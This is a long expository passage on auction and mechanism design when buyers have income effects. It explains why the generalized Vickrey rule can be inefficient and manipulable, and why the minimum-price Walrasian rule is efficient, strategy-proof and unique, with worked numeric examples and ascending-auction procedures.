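Suppose a buyer who gets an object of value v and pays p has utility v − p², where v is 100 for object a and 36 for object b. A buyer who starts with no object and has paid nothing would pay up to 10 for a or up to 6 for b. The other buyers' reports set the price of a at 7 and the price of b at 2.9.

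| Object | Willingness to pay | Price | Difference | Utility at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 7 | 3 | 100 − 49 = 51 |
| b | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 36 − 8.41 = 27.59 |

The rule gives the buyer b, because 3.1 is more than 3. The buyer would much rather have a, and can get it for 7 by claiming to be willing to pay 10.2.

The mistake comes from comparing the objects at payments of 10 for a and 6 for b, which would use up the buyer's whole gain from either. At payments that high, an extra pound reduces the buyer's utility a lot, so a seems to be worth only 4 more than b. But if b costs 2.9, the buyer would pay up to √(64 + 8.41), or about 8.5, for a, which is a premium of 5.6. The actual price difference is 4.1, so the buyer would rather have a, even though the difference exceeds the rule's figure of 4.

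One such person is enough to make a sale inefficient. Morimoto and Serizawa give an example with two objects and three people, where persons 2 and 3 have linear utility:

| Person | Willingness to pay for A | Willingness to pay for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |

Starting with neither object, person 1 would pay more for B than for A. At lower prices, however, person 1 likes A better, and prefers A at 6 to B at 5. The generalized Vickrey rule sells B to person 1 for 5 and A to person 3 for 4, so the seller receives 9. Suppose the seller instead sold A to person 1 for 6 and B to person 2 for 5, and paid 2 to person 3. Person 1 would be better off, the other two would be as well off as before, and the seller would still have 9. Person 1 can also get A at 6 by lying, for instance by claiming to be willing to pay 8 for A and 5 for B.

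### No upper bound on the inefficiency or the gain from lying

A designer might accept these faults if they were always small. Zhou and Serizawa show that they need not be, using two examples in which every amount is a multiple of a number r. With r = 1, the first example has two objects and these three people:

| Person | Willingness to pay for a | Willingness to pay for b | Other pairs that the person finds equally good |
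| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | a at 1 and b at 0; a at 3 and b at 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | a at 3 and b with a gift of 2; a at 8 and b at 2 |

Person 3 would pay three times as much for b as for a, but only when starting with neither object. If b costs 2, person 3 would pay up to 8 to have a instead.

Total willingness to pay is largest, at 50, when person 2 gets a and person 3 gets b. Without person 2, the others could reach 1 + 30 = 31 instead of 30, so person 2 pays 1. Without person 3, the others could reach 20 + 2 = 22 instead of 20, so person 3 pays 2. The seller collects 3. If the seller posted prices of 1 for a and 2 for b, persons 2 and 3 would both want a, so these are not equilibrium prices.

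The lowest equilibrium prices are 3 for a and 2 for b, and they reverse the assignment. Person 3 prefers a at 3 to b at 2, and buys a. Person 2 is indifferent between the two at these prices, and buys b. Person 1 is indifferent between buying b and buying nothing, and buys nothing. Neither price can be lower. If b cost less than 2, all three people would want an object, but there are only two. If b cost 2 or more and a cost less than 3, persons 2 and 3 would both choose a.

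Starting from the Vickrey outcome, everyone can gain at once:

| Person | Vickrey outcome | Alternative | Why the alternative is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | nothing, and receives 0.5 | more money |
| 2 | a for 1 | b, and receives 0.5 | b for 0 would be as good as a for 1 |
| 3 | b for 2 | a for 7.5 | a for 8 would be as good as b for 2 |

The seller's revenue rises from 3 to 6.5 as well.

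Nobody in this example could have gained by lying. Person 3 could have had a under the rule, but only for 12, and prefers b at 2. That price of 12 is far too high. It includes 10 that is supposed to be person 2's loss from having b instead of a, since person 2 would pay 20 for a and 10 for b. But person 2 is paying only 1 for a and would accept b in its place if b were free, so the true loss is 1.

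The designer cannot detect this inefficiency from the reports. Persons 2 and 3 would make the same reports if they had linear utility, with values equal to the willingness to pay in the table, and the Vickrey outcome would then be efficient. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to ask what people would pay for one object when they already have another at a given price.

In the second example, persons 1 and 2 are as before, but person 3 would now pay up to 35 for a and up to 8 for b, and finds a at 10 as good as b at 4. If person 3 reports honestly, they get a for 12. The other people's reports have not changed, so b is still available to person 3 for 2, but the rule picks a because 35 − 12 = 23 is greater than 8 − 2 = 6. Person 3 would prefer b at 2, which is better than b at 4, and b at 4 is as good as a at 10, which is better than a at 12. Person 3 can get b for 2 by reporting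 the preferences from the first example, and gains more from this lie than from a discount of 2 on a.

Because r can be any positive number, these examples can involve millions of pounds. Zhou and Serizawa measure the inefficiency by how much extra revenue per person the seller could collect while making everyone better off. They measure the gain from a lie by the discount that would make the honest outcome just as good for the liar. When any preferences are possible, neither amount has an upper bound. They also find unbounded errors in ascending auctions that raise prices in fixed steps.

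These results are about absolute sums. Doubling r doubles both the loss and everyone's willingness to pay, so the loss stays the same relative to the stakes. In the first example, the seller misses out on 3.5 when the objects are worth about 50 to the people who get them. A designer who knows that nobody would pay more than £1 million for any object can bound the lost revenue at £1 million per person. But such a bound is no help in the large sales where linear utility is most doubtful.

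### Fees that depend on other people's reports

With Groves payments, a designer can add to each agent's payment any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Morimoto and Serizawa show that the designer loses this freedom when there are income effects, even with a single object for sale.

In one example, two people compete for an object. Person 1 pays no entry fee. Person 2 pays a fee equal to person 1's reported willingness to pay, whether or not person 2 wins. The seller then charges the winner the most that the loser, after paying any fee, would have paid for the object. Person 2 cannot influence the fee and person 1 doesn't pay it, so neither seems to have a reason to lie.

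Person 1 would pay up to 4 for the object. After paying a fee of 4, person 2 would pay up to 2 more for it, so person 1 wins and pays 2. If person 1 claims to be willing to pay 7, the fee rises to 7. This leaves person 2 with less money and willing to pay only 1 more for the object, so person 1 still wins but pays only 1. If person 2 had linear utility, the fee would not affect person 2's bid, and person 1 would gain nothing by lying.

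Entry fees that the seller fixes in advance don't cause this problem, because no report can change them. Rebates that depend on reports cause the same problem in reverse. A group deciding on a shared project might want to return some of the money it collects. With linear utility, it could safely base each member's rebate on the others' reports. But with income effects, a rebate to one member can change what that member would pay for the project, and therefore what the others owe.

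### When one choice has to suit everyone

In all these sales, each person cares only about their own object and payment. Payments can do less when a group must choose one alternative for everybody, such as the site of a shared warehouse. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied such choices without payments in the 1970s. They proved that if there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any way, a deterministic strategy-proof rule that can choose every alternative must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person's favourite always wins. With linear utility, the Vickrey rule uses payments to be strategy-proof without being a dictatorship.

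Ma, Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, show that payments no longer provide an escape if utility can fall in any continuous way as the payment rises. They prove this for two people and at least three alternatives, and impose four conditions:

- The rule is strategy-proof.
- It never pays anyone.
- It is deterministic, except that it may break ties at random.
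- It is unanimous: if both people have the same favourite when everything is free, the rule chooses it and charges nothing.

Only a dictatorship meets all four, and the dictator pays nothing.

The proof starts from the prices each person faces under any strategy-proof rule. Each alternative has a price that depends only on the other person's report, and the rule must choose an alternative that is best for both people at their own prices. If the rule is also unanimous, each person can have the other's favourite for free, because the rule would choose it at no charge if both reported it as their favourite, and a person's own report cannot affect the prices they face.

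Suppose two firms are choosing between sites a, b and c for their warehouse. Firm 1 has linear utility and values the sites at 10, 6 and 0. The Vickrey rule would charge firm 2 whatever firm 1 loses by not having a, which is 0 for a, 4 for b and 10 for c. Firm 2 has the following utilities:

| Site | Firm 2's utility if it pays p | Price | Firm 2's utility at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
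| a | 1 − p | 0 | 1 |
| b | 20 − 4p | 4 | 4 |
| c | 15 − p/2 | 10 | 10 |

At these prices, firm 2 wants c. But firm 2 likes b best when every site is free, so firm 1 can have b for free, and firm 1 prefers that to c at any price. No site is best for both firms, so a strategy-proof rule can't use these prices.

This could not happen if firm 2's utility were linear in money, since it prefers b to c when both are free and c costs more. The price of c is higher because firm 1 likes c more than b. Firm 2 still chooses c because each pound it pays lowers its utility eight times as much if the warehouse is at b, perhaps because b needs far more building work.

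Ma and colleagues use this kind of conflict to show that each firm's report must either make that firm's second choice free for the other firm or price everything below that second choice out of the other firm's reach. They then work through the possible rankings and find that one of the firms must be a dictator.

They expected the result to hold for more than two people but did not prove it. In their later paper on social choice, Ma and colleagues allow any number of people and drop the requirements that the rule pay nobody and leave nobody worse off. Dictatorship is still the only possibility under fairly small departures from linear utility. In one of their examples, utility from each alternative falls in a straight line as the payment rises, but the line can have either of two slopes, as firm 2's utilities from b and c do.

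One way out is to rule out preferences like firm 2's. If everyone's preferences are parallel, the generalized Vickrey rule meets all four conditions, is individually rational, and treats all people alike and all alternatives alike. The 2016 paper shows that with two people and at least three alternatives, no rule has all seven of these properties if the possible preferences include all the linear ones and even one that is not parallel. Together, the seven properties require each person to pay, for any alternative, exactly what the other person would pay to get their own favourite instead of getting that alternative for free.

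The impossibility also doesn't apply to choices between two alternatives, or to sales where each person takes at most one object. The warehouse firms had a problem because a single site had to be best for both. Buyers of separate objects can each have a different favourite, and the seller can raise prices until no two of them need the same object.

If only one person can win and the losers don't care who does, honesty can be a dominant strategy without any payments. Harrenstein, Máhr and de Weerdt, in *A Qualitative Vickrey Auction*, consider a buyer with a fixed budget, such as a government that will spend £10 million on a bridge. The government publishes a ranking of every combination of design and builder. Each firm then makes a secret offer to build one design, and the firm whose offer ranks highest wins. The winner can build the design it offered or any other of its designs that the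 government ranks above the best losing offer.

A firm's best strategy is to offer the design the government likes most among those the firm would be willing to build for the money. As in the taxi auction, a firm's offer affects only whether it wins, because the runner-up's offer determines what the winner may choose from. This holds for any preferences the firms have over their own designs. If the offers are sums of money for a single object and the seller prefers higher sums, this is the ordinary second-price auction.

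## One object per person: charging the lowest equilibrium prices

When objects differ, the generalized Vickrey rule can leave people with an object they don't want at the prices they face. Under the minimum-price rule, the seller charges the lowest prices at which everyone can have something they most want. If nobody gets more than one object, this rule is efficient and strategy-proof whatever the income effects. Several theorems show that no other rule meets the same requirements.

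### Prices at which everyone gets what they want

Suppose the seller posts a price for every object and going without costs nothing. A person's demand set consists of the option they like best at those prices, or all of the best options if there is a tie. Going without can be one of them. The prices are equilibrium prices if the seller can give everyone an option from their demand set with only zero-priced objects left over. Economists call these prices, together with the assignment, a Walrasian equilibrium.

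In this example, three buyers compete for two objects, a and b. Buyers 1 and 2 have quasi-linear utility. Buyer 1 values a at 3 and b at 1, and buyer 2 values a at 1 and b at 3. Buyer 3 would pay up to 1 for a or 2 for b, and is indifferent between a at any price t and b at 2t. Buyer 3's utility could be 2 − 2p for a and 2 − p for b, where p is the price paid. Each pound spent then reduces utility twice as much if buyer 3 has a, perhaps because a still needs expensive repairs. The premium buyer 3 would pay for b over a is 1 when a costs 1 but only 0.50 when a costs 0.50, so buyer 3's utility is not quasi-linear.

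If a costs 1 and b costs 2, the buyers' utilities are:

| Buyer | From a | From b | From nothing | Demand set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, b, nothing |

Buyer 1 can have a, buyer 2 can have b and buyer 3 can go without, so these are equilibrium prices. They are also the lowest. If the price of a were below 1, all three buyers would strictly prefer a to nothing, so each would need an object, but there are only two. If the price of a were at least 1 and the price of b were below 2, buyers 2 and 3 would both want only b.

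The generalized Vickrey rule happens to charge the same amounts here, although it need not when the objects differ.

### Why there is always a lowest list of prices

Equilibrium prices exist even if nobody's utility is linear. This can be shown with an auction in which people bid in steps of a penny. Anyone without an object picks the one they would like best at a penny above its current price, and takes it from whoever holds it. The bidding must stop, because every bid raises a price and nobody bids more than they would pay. At that point everyone has an option that is within a penny of being their best, and nobody has bid for the leftover objects, so these are still free. If the auction is repeated with smaller and smaller steps, some assignment keeps recurring with prices that approach a limit, because the number of possible assignments is finite and the prices stay within fixed bounds.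 Preferences vary continuously with prices, so at the limit everyone has one of their best options. The argument uses only how people rank the objects at given prices. Ahmet Alkan and David Gale proved in 1990 that equilibria exist in a more general model.

There are usually many lists of equilibrium prices. In the example, object a can have any price from 1 to 3, and object b any price from 2 to 3. Gabrielle Demange and David Gale proved in 1985 that one list always has the lowest equilibrium price for every object at once. This isn't obvious, because a lower price for one object might have required a higher price for another.

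To see why, suppose p and q are any two lists of equilibrium prices, and let S be the set of objects that are cheaper under p. Anyone who is better off under p than under q must get an object in S under p, since any other option would cost them no more under q. Conversely, every object in S has a buyer under q, because its price under q is above zero, and that buyer is better off under p because they could buy the same object for less. So the number of people who are better off under p equals the number of objects in S, and these people get those objects under both lists.

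Charging the lower of the two prices for each object also gives an equilibrium. The people who are better off under p get what they get under p, and everyone else gets what they get under q. This is an equilibrium because no two people receive the same object, everyone gets one of their best options at the new prices, and leftover objects are free. In the example, prices of 1 and 3 form an equilibrium, and so do prices of 3 and 2. Taking the lower price of each object gives 1 and 2. Taking the higher one gives 3 and 3, the highest equilibrium prices.

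Ties may allow several assignments at the lowest prices, but each person is indifferent among them. If there are more people than objects, every object has a positive price, because someone gets no object and would take a free one. If there are at least as many objects as people, at least one person pays nothing.

### Checking that prices are the lowest

Morimoto and Serizawa give a test for the lowest equilibrium prices that requires only counting. Prices are the lowest equilibrium prices exactly when no set of objects is overdemanded and no set is weakly underdemanded. A set is overdemanded if the number of people who want only objects in it is greater than the number of objects in it. A set is weakly underdemanded if all its objects have positive prices and the number of people who want at least one of them is no greater than the number of objects.

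At prices of 1 and 2, the example passes:

| Set | Buyers whose whole demand set is in it | Buyers who want something in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| a and b | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |

In every row, the middle column has no more buyers than the set has objects, and the last column has more. At prices of 2 and 2.50, only buyer 1 wants a, so a is weakly underdemanded and its price is too high. At prices of 1 and 1.50, buyers 2 and 3 both want only b, so b is overdemanded.

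Prices that pass the test are the lowest equilibrium prices. To see why, suppose another equilibrium had lower prices for k objects and the same prices for the rest. At the original prices, more than k people wanted at least one of those k objects. At the lower prices, all these people want only objects among the k, so the set is overdemanded and the lower prices can't be equilibrium prices.

The other direction is harder to prove. Debasis Mishra and Dolf Talman proved it for quasi-linear preferences in 2010 by showing that the seller can lower the prices in a weakly underdemanded set by the same small amount and still have an equilibrium. That doesn't work for someone like buyer 3, who is indifferent between a at 1 and b at 2. If both prices fell by 0.10, buyer 3 would strictly prefer a. To keep buyer 3 indifferent, the price of b would have to fall by twice as much as the price of a. Morimoto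 and Serizawa prove that an equilibrium with lower prices exists in such cases too.

The test also shows why the prices cannot be lower. If x has a positive price, at least two people want it, so someone other than its buyer does. If that person bought another object with a positive price, at least three people want one or both of those objects, which brings in a third person. Repeating this step eventually leads to someone who has no object or a free one. Every object with a positive price is therefore at the end of a chain that starts with such a person, and each person in the chain is indifferent between what they have and the next object.

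In the previous section's first example of unbounded errors, the lowest equilibrium prices were 3 for a and 2 for b. The price of b is the most that person 1, who gets no object and pays nothing, would pay for b. The price of a is the most that person 2, who buys b at 2, would pay to have a instead. The generalized Vickrey rule never uses person 2's amount.

Amounts like this can also determine who gets an object. In Morimoto and Serizawa's example of how the generalized Vickrey rule fails, person 1 prefers A at 6 to B at 5, so under the minimum-price rule person 1 buys A for 6 and person 2 gets B. With linear utility, person 1 would buy B for 5 and person 3 would get A for 4. Person 1's preferences therefore determine whether person 2 or person 3 gets the other object.

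### Why the rule is efficient and lying does not pay

The rule is efficient for the same reason that the Vickrey rule in units of utility is efficient when each buyer takes at most one object. Everyone gets a best option at the posted prices, so any change that helps some buyers and hurts none would require charging less than those prices. Every object with a positive price is sold, so the seller can't make up the loss with other sales. The same argument applies at all equilibrium prices, not only the lowest.

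Honesty, however, depends on the prices being the lowest. Suppose that a group of k people lie and that each of them gains:

1. Each of the k liars must now get an object for less than its honest price, because at the honest prices they liked that object no better than what they had.
2. By the counting test, more than k people wanted at least one of these k objects at the honest prices, so someone outside the group did.
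3. That person reported honestly, and an object they wanted is now cheaper. They must therefore be better off too, which means that they also get an object for less than its honest price.
4. There are now k + 1 people with k + 1 cheaper objects, and the same reasoning brings in another honest person, and then another.

Eventually there are more such people than objects, which is impossible. With k = 1, this proves that the rule is strategy-proof. Demange and Gale proved the result for groups, and Morimoto and Serizawa gave the proof from the counting test. In the example, buyers 1 and 2 can't both pay less by lying together, because buyer 3 would then want an object as well.

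The result does not cover bribes. If buyer 3 claimed to want nothing, buyers 1 and 2 would get their favourite objects for free and save a total of 3. Buyer 3 would be no worse off, and buyers 1 and 2 could share the savings with buyer 3 afterwards.

### Why higher equilibrium prices invite lies

If the seller charged the highest equilibrium prices in the example, buyer 1 would pay 3 for a and gain nothing. If buyer 1 instead claimed that a was worth 1.50, buyer 1 would still get it and pay only 1.50.

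Robles, Núñez and Robles (2024), in *Monotonic transformation of preferences and Walrasian equilibrium in allocation problems*, show that buyers can use very simple lies to manipulate any rule that chooses equilibrium prices other than the lowest. In one of their examples, the lowest prices are 5 and 3 and the highest are 7 and 5. A buyer who pays 5 for the second object under the highest prices can bring the prices down to 6 and 4 by understating their willingness to pay as 4.

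In general, a buyer who is paying too much can tell such a lie by claiming to want only the object they would get at the lowest prices, and to be willing to pay slightly more than its lowest price. The lowest prices are still equilibrium prices after this report. Robles and colleagues prove that the buyer then gets the object in every equilibrium, so its price can't be higher than the buyer's reported willingness to pay. In practice, the buyer would need a good guess of the lowest price to do this.

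### Uniqueness from efficiency

Morimoto and Serizawa prove that when there are more people than objects, the minimum-price rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational and never pays a person who gets no object. The result covers all rules, including those that don't charge equilibrium prices. They assume that people may have any preferences that meet the model's four mild conditions.

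Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2025), in *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices*, explain the idea with a single object. Suppose two bidders would pay at most 10 and 6, so the lowest equilibrium price is 6. If a rule charged the winner 8, the winner could claim a limit of 7. They would still win, by efficiency, and would pay at most 7, by individual rationality. If the rule charged only 4, a first bidder whose true limit was 5 could gain by claiming 10.

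With many objects, the proof has the same two halves. The first shows that everyone does at least as well as at the lowest equilibrium prices, and the second that nobody pays less than the lowest equilibrium price of what they get. Together, these mean that everyone gets an option from their demand set at exactly its price. For the second half, Morimoto and Serizawa replace everyone's preferences with ones that make all the options equally good at the lowest prices, then restore the true preferences one person at a time. If someone paid less than the lowest price once their true preferences were restored, a person with the replacement preferences would have gained by reporting the true ones, which strategy-proofness rules out.

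A seller often knows something about what buyers want. For example, all buyers may prefer a flat on a higher floor to one on a lower floor at the same price. If fewer preferences are possible, buyers have fewer ways to lie, so more rules might be strategy-proof. Zhou and Serizawa (2016), in *Strategy-Proofness and Efficiency for Non-Quasi-linear and Common-Tiered-Object Preferences*, find that in several such cases, under some further conditions, the minimum-price rule is still the only one that meets the requirements, even if all income effects are positive. These cases include buyers who all rank the objects in the same order, and buyers who agree on tiers, such as the floors of a building, but not on the ranking within a tier.

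### When the seller has a use for the objects

The results so far assume that unsold objects are worthless to the seller, although a government could use unsold land or spectrum itself. Wakabayashi and colleagues let the seller value each object a at a known amount v_a, and subtract the values of the objects sold from revenue when judging efficiency. They also allow any number of people and objects, which matters because a strong competitor can deter smaller bidders and leave fewer bidders than objects.

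The rule then needs reserve prices. No object's price may be below its reserve, and an unsold object's price equals its reserve instead of zero. In the example, a reserve of 1.50 on a would raise its lowest equilibrium price from 1 to 1.50, while the other price would stay at 2 and the winners would be the same. Honest reporting remains each buyer's best strategy for any reserves the seller fixes in advance, but the rule is efficient for all preferences only if each reserve equals v_a. If the seller had no use for a but set a reserve of 4, a would go unsold even though buyer 1 would pay 3 for it.

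Wakabayashi and colleagues prove that the minimum-price rule with these reserves is the only efficient, strategy-proof rule that is individually rational for buyers and satisfies no subsidy. These requirements don't include reserve prices, and efficiency alone would not impose them, because a slightly lower payment often leaves the assignment unchanged. For example, a rule could sell two objects at half their value to the seller for one particular combination of preferences and still be efficient.

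The proof has to differ from Morimoto and Serizawa's 2015 proof, which relies on the m-th highest willingness to pay for an object, where m is the number of objects. That value doesn't exist if there are fewer than m people. The no-subsidy requirement also has to be stronger than a ban on paying people who get no object. If there are at least as many objects as people and the seller has no use for them, everyone can get an object, so a rule that also pays everyone a fixed amount would satisfy that ban.

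### Uniqueness from revenue

A private seller may care more about revenue than efficiency. In *Multi-object auction design*, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2017) therefore replace efficiency with two weaker requirements. Equal treatment of equals means that two people who report the same preferences end up equally well off. No wastage means that the seller sells every object. They prove that, when there are more people than objects, the minimum-price rule raises at least as much revenue as any other rule that meets both requirements and is strategy-proof, individually rational and free of subsidies. This holds for every combination of preferences, so the seller does not need to predict what bidders will want.

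The result requires the possible preferences to be varied enough. For any object a and any price for it, some possible buyer must want a at that price even if every other object is free, but want nothing once all prices are a little higher. The set of all quasi-linear preferences and the set of all preferences with positive income effects both satisfy this condition.

To see how the proof works, suppose that a buyer would get object a for 5 at the lowest equilibrium prices, but does worse under some rival rule:

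1. Let this buyer claim to want almost nothing but a, and to be willing to pay just over 5 for it. If the rival rule then gave the buyer a, the payment would be at most just over 5, and the lie would have paid off. So the buyer doesn't get a.
2. By no wastage, somebody else gets a.
3. That person must pay more than 5. If they paid 5 or less, they would still get a on the same terms after copying the first buyer's report. Equal treatment would then require the first buyer to be just as well off without a, which would take a gift of money.
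4. The second person is therefore also worse off than at the lowest equilibrium prices, and the argument starts again with them.

Each round adds a new person who would have received an object at the lowest equilibrium prices, until there are more such people than objects, which is impossible. So nobody does worse under the rival rule than at those prices, and therefore nobody pays more than the lowest equilibrium price of the object they get.

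*Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasilinear preferences* (Sakai and Serizawa, 2020) extends the result to any number of people and objects, and shows that only the minimum-price rule raises the highest revenue. If all preferences with positive income effects are possible, this holds even among rules that pay some people, as long as there is a limit to the seller's total loss.

Kazumura and colleagues apply the result to the Indian Premier League's sale of eight city cricket teams for more than $700 million. One owner would have struggled to run two teams, bidders relied on bank loans, and the new league had good reason to want a team in every city.

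No wastage is the most debatable assumption, as Kazumura and colleagues acknowledge, because it rules out reserve prices. If two risk-neutral bidders have values spread evenly between £0 and £100, a second-price auction raises about £33 on average. A reserve of £50 increases this to about £42, although the object goes unsold a quarter of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful to a seller who can't credibly commit to keeping unsold objects. India, for instance, planned to re-auction the many blocks of spectrum it failed to sell in 2016.

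### Uniqueness from equal treatment

In their 2026 paper on equity, Kazumura and colleagues show that the seller doesn't need to aim for high revenue to arrive at the minimum-price rule. If there are at least two objects and more people than objects, and people may have any preferences that meet the four mild conditions, it is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment of equals, no wastage, strategy-proofness, individual rationality and no subsidy. They point out that equal treatment is easier to check than efficiency and has more legal force. Bidders in the United States have sued auctioneers over discriminatory rules, while an inefficient auction usually breaks no law.

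Each of the following rules breaks just one requirement of the 2015 theorem about efficiency, and just one of the 2026 theorem about equal treatment:

| Rule | Broken requirement (efficiency theorem) | Broken requirement (equal-treatment theorem) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge the highest equilibrium prices | Strategy-proofness | Strategy-proofness |
| Sell nothing and charge nothing | Efficiency | No wastage |
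| Charge the lowest prices plus the same fixed fee for everyone | Individual rationality | Individual rationality |
| Charge the lowest prices minus the same fixed gift for everyone | No subsidy | No subsidy |
| Give buyer 1 a favourite object for free and charge the others the lowest prices for the rest | Efficiency | Equal treatment of equals |

The efficiency theorem also holds if everyone has quasi-linear preferences, but the equal-treatment theorem does not. Ryan Tierney found other rules that meet its five requirements in that case. This may seem odd, because equal treatment appears more restrictive when preferences are quasi-linear. Suppose that three buyers would each pay at most 10 for either of two objects, x and y. If they have quasi-linear preferences, their preferences are identical. One buyer gets no object and gains nothing, so equal treatment requires that the two winners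 also gain nothing, and each pays 10. With income effects, the three may have different preferences even if each would pay at most 10 for either object when starting with no object and no payment. Equal treatment then does not directly restrict what they pay.

But income effects also give the proof more preferences to work with. Suppose that a rule sold x to buyer 1 for 6. Kazumura and colleagues derive a contradiction by replacing the buyers' preferences one at a time:

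1. Replace buyer 1's preferences with ones that favour x at 6 over y for free, but under which buyer 1, starting from nothing, would pay 12 for y and only 6.50 for x. Buyer 1 must still get x for 6, since otherwise someone with the new preferences would gain by reporting the old ones.
2. Somebody else must get y, say buyer 2. Replace buyer 2's preferences in the same way, with x and y exchanged. Buyer 2 keeps y, and buyer 1 still gets x, for at most 6.50.
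3. Buyer 3 now has nothing and would like to have x at that price. Replace buyer 1's preferences with a copy of buyer 3's. The copy could get x by imitating the previous buyer 1, so it must do better than nothing, and by equal treatment so must buyer 3.
4. These two therefore take both objects, and buyer 2 goes without. But the lowest equilibrium prices are still 10 for each object, and buyer 2 would pay 12 for x. Buyer 2 is worse off than at the lowest prices, which the proof of the revenue theorem showed to be impossible.

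The preferences in the first two steps can't be linear. A person with linear utility who prefers x at 6 to y for free must value x at least 6 more than y, so they can't be willing to pay more for y than for x. The new buyer 1 prefers y when starting from nothing, but switches to x when x is cheap enough.

If the seller can rule out such reversals, the theorem may no longer apply. Other rules besides the minimum-price rule have the five properties when all income effects are positive, or when the objects are identical and there are at least two. In either case, equal treatment and selling every object no longer guarantee efficiency, so a designer who wants to ensure it has to require it directly.

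## Computing the lowest equilibrium prices

To use the minimum-price rule, a seller has to find the lowest equilibrium prices. If utility is linear in money, the Vickrey formula gives them directly. Otherwise, the seller can run an auction in which prices rise to the lowest equilibrium level, or collect more detailed reports and calculate the prices from those.

### Raising the prices of overdemanded objects

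Gabrielle Demange, David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor published two auctions for this purpose in 1986. In the exact auction, all prices start at zero and the auctioneer repeats three steps:

1. Everyone reports their demand set at the current prices.
2. The auctioneer looks for a minimal overdemanded set. This is a set of objects that is overdemanded (more people want only objects in it than it has objects) and contains no smaller overdemanded set.
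3. If there is one, the auctioneer raises the price of every object in it by one step. If there is none, the auction ends and everyone gets something from their demand set.

With steps of £10, the auction of two market stalls to Ann, Ben and Cara would go like this:

| Corner price | Inner price | Ann wants | Ben wants | Cara wants | Prices that rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | corner | corner | corner | corner |
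| 10 | 0 | corner | either | corner | corner |
| 20 | 0 | corner | inner | either | both |
| 30 | 10 | corner | inner | either | both |
| 40 | 20 | corner | inner | either | both |
| 50 | 30 | corner | inner | either or nothing | none |

Ann pays £50 and Ben pays £30, which are their Vickrey payments, and nobody has had to state a value.

This works because all the values are multiples of £10, so the prices land exactly on the points where someone becomes indifferent. Zhou and Serizawa show how badly the auction can go if values are slightly off this grid, even when utility is linear. Suppose the step is £1 and there are two buyers:

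| Buyer | Value of a | Value of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £100.10 | £100.20 |
| 2 | £100.10 | £100.30 |

The lowest equilibrium prices are zero for a and 10p for b, since buyer 1 is then content with a. In the auction, both buyers first want b, so its price rises to £1. Both then want a, so its price also rises to £1, and both want b again. This continues until each object costs £101, more than either buyer would pay. The auction ends after 202 price rises with nothing sold, although each buyer would have paid £100 for either object.

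Buyer 2 could have prevented this by claiming to prefer a to b. Then no object would have been overdemanded at the start, and both buyers would have got one for free.

A step of 10p would fix this case. If all the values are rational, some step always works, but the seller would need to know the values to choose it. Zhou and Serizawa also give an example with three buyers and irrational values in which every step fails. Without linear utility, a step that works is even less likely to exist, because the premium a buyer would pay for one object over another changes as prices rise.

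### Outbidding by a fixed step

The approximate auction works like the penny auction used to show why equilibrium prices exist, but its bidding step can be any size. People without an object wait in a queue, and the auctioneer calls them one at a time. The person called can take an unclaimed object for free, outbid the holder of another object by one step, or leave. The American spectrum auctions are similar, except that bidders can buy several licences.

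This auction works well for the two buyers above. Whoever goes first takes b for free, and the other prefers a for free to b for £1. Neither is more than 10p worse off than at the lowest equilibrium prices.

With quasi-linear utility, every final price differs from the lowest equilibrium price by at most the step multiplied by the number of people or the number of objects, whichever is smaller. If 20 bidders compete for five licences in steps of £1,000, no price is off by more than £5,000, and no bidder can gain more than £10,000 by lying.

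Zhou and Serizawa prove that without linear utility, no such limit exists for a step fixed in advance. Here is a version of one of their examples, again with a step of £1:

| Buyer | Utility from a at price p | Utility from b at price p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 − p | 300 − p |
| 2 | 1,000 − 400p | 1,000 − p |
| 3 | 0.50 − p | 0.60 − p |

Buyer 1 takes b for free. Buyer 2 would rather have a for free than b for £1, so takes a. Buyer 3 would have to pay £1 for either object, so leaves. The seller collects nothing, but the lowest equilibrium prices are £0.50 for a and £200 for b.

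Buyer 3's bid of 50p is too small for the auction to register. If object a cost 50p, buyer 2 would lose 200 units of utility by paying for it, and would rather pay anything up to £200 for object b. So an error of 50p in one price causes an error of £200 in the other, whereas with linear utility it would cause an error of only about 50p. A factor of 400 is extreme, but errors are magnified to a lesser degree whenever the value of a pound to a buyer depends on which object they get.

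Prices can also end up far above the lowest equilibrium prices. In another of Zhou and Serizawa's examples, those are £0.50 for a and £99.10 for b, and two of the three buyers find a at about £0.50 roughly as good as b at £99. Once b costs £99, the next bid has to be £100, which is more than either of these two would pay. They turn to a and bid against each other until one of them gets it for £98. The loser could have had a for free by pretending from the start that a was worth only £1.50 and b only £2.

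For any given preferences, the prices approach the lowest equilibrium prices as the step shrinks, whatever the order of the queue. In the example where b sold for nothing, a step of 1p would bring its price to within about £5 of £200, after about 20,000 bids. But the seller can't tell in advance how small the step needs to be, because that depends on the preferences.

Zhou and Serizawa still recommend this type of auction over the exact one if the seller chooses the step carefully. Even without linear utility, nobody would rather have another object at one step above its final price. This limits how inefficient the outcome can be, but not how much someone can gain by lying.

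### Letting prices rise continuously

Running the exact auction continuously, instead of in steps, also avoids jumping over the lowest equilibrium prices. Morimoto and Serizawa study an auction in which people report their demand sets at every moment, and the auctioneer raises all the prices in a minimal overdemanded set at no less than some fixed speed. They prove that the prices reach the lowest equilibrium prices in finite time, whatever the income effects.

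A counting argument shows why no price rises above its lowest equilibrium level. Call an object finished if its price has reached that level, and suppose the auctioneer is about to raise the prices of a minimal overdemanded set that includes k finished objects.

1. More people want only objects in this set than the set has objects. Its unfinished objects are not overdemanded by themselves, because the set is minimal. So more than k of these people want at least one finished object.
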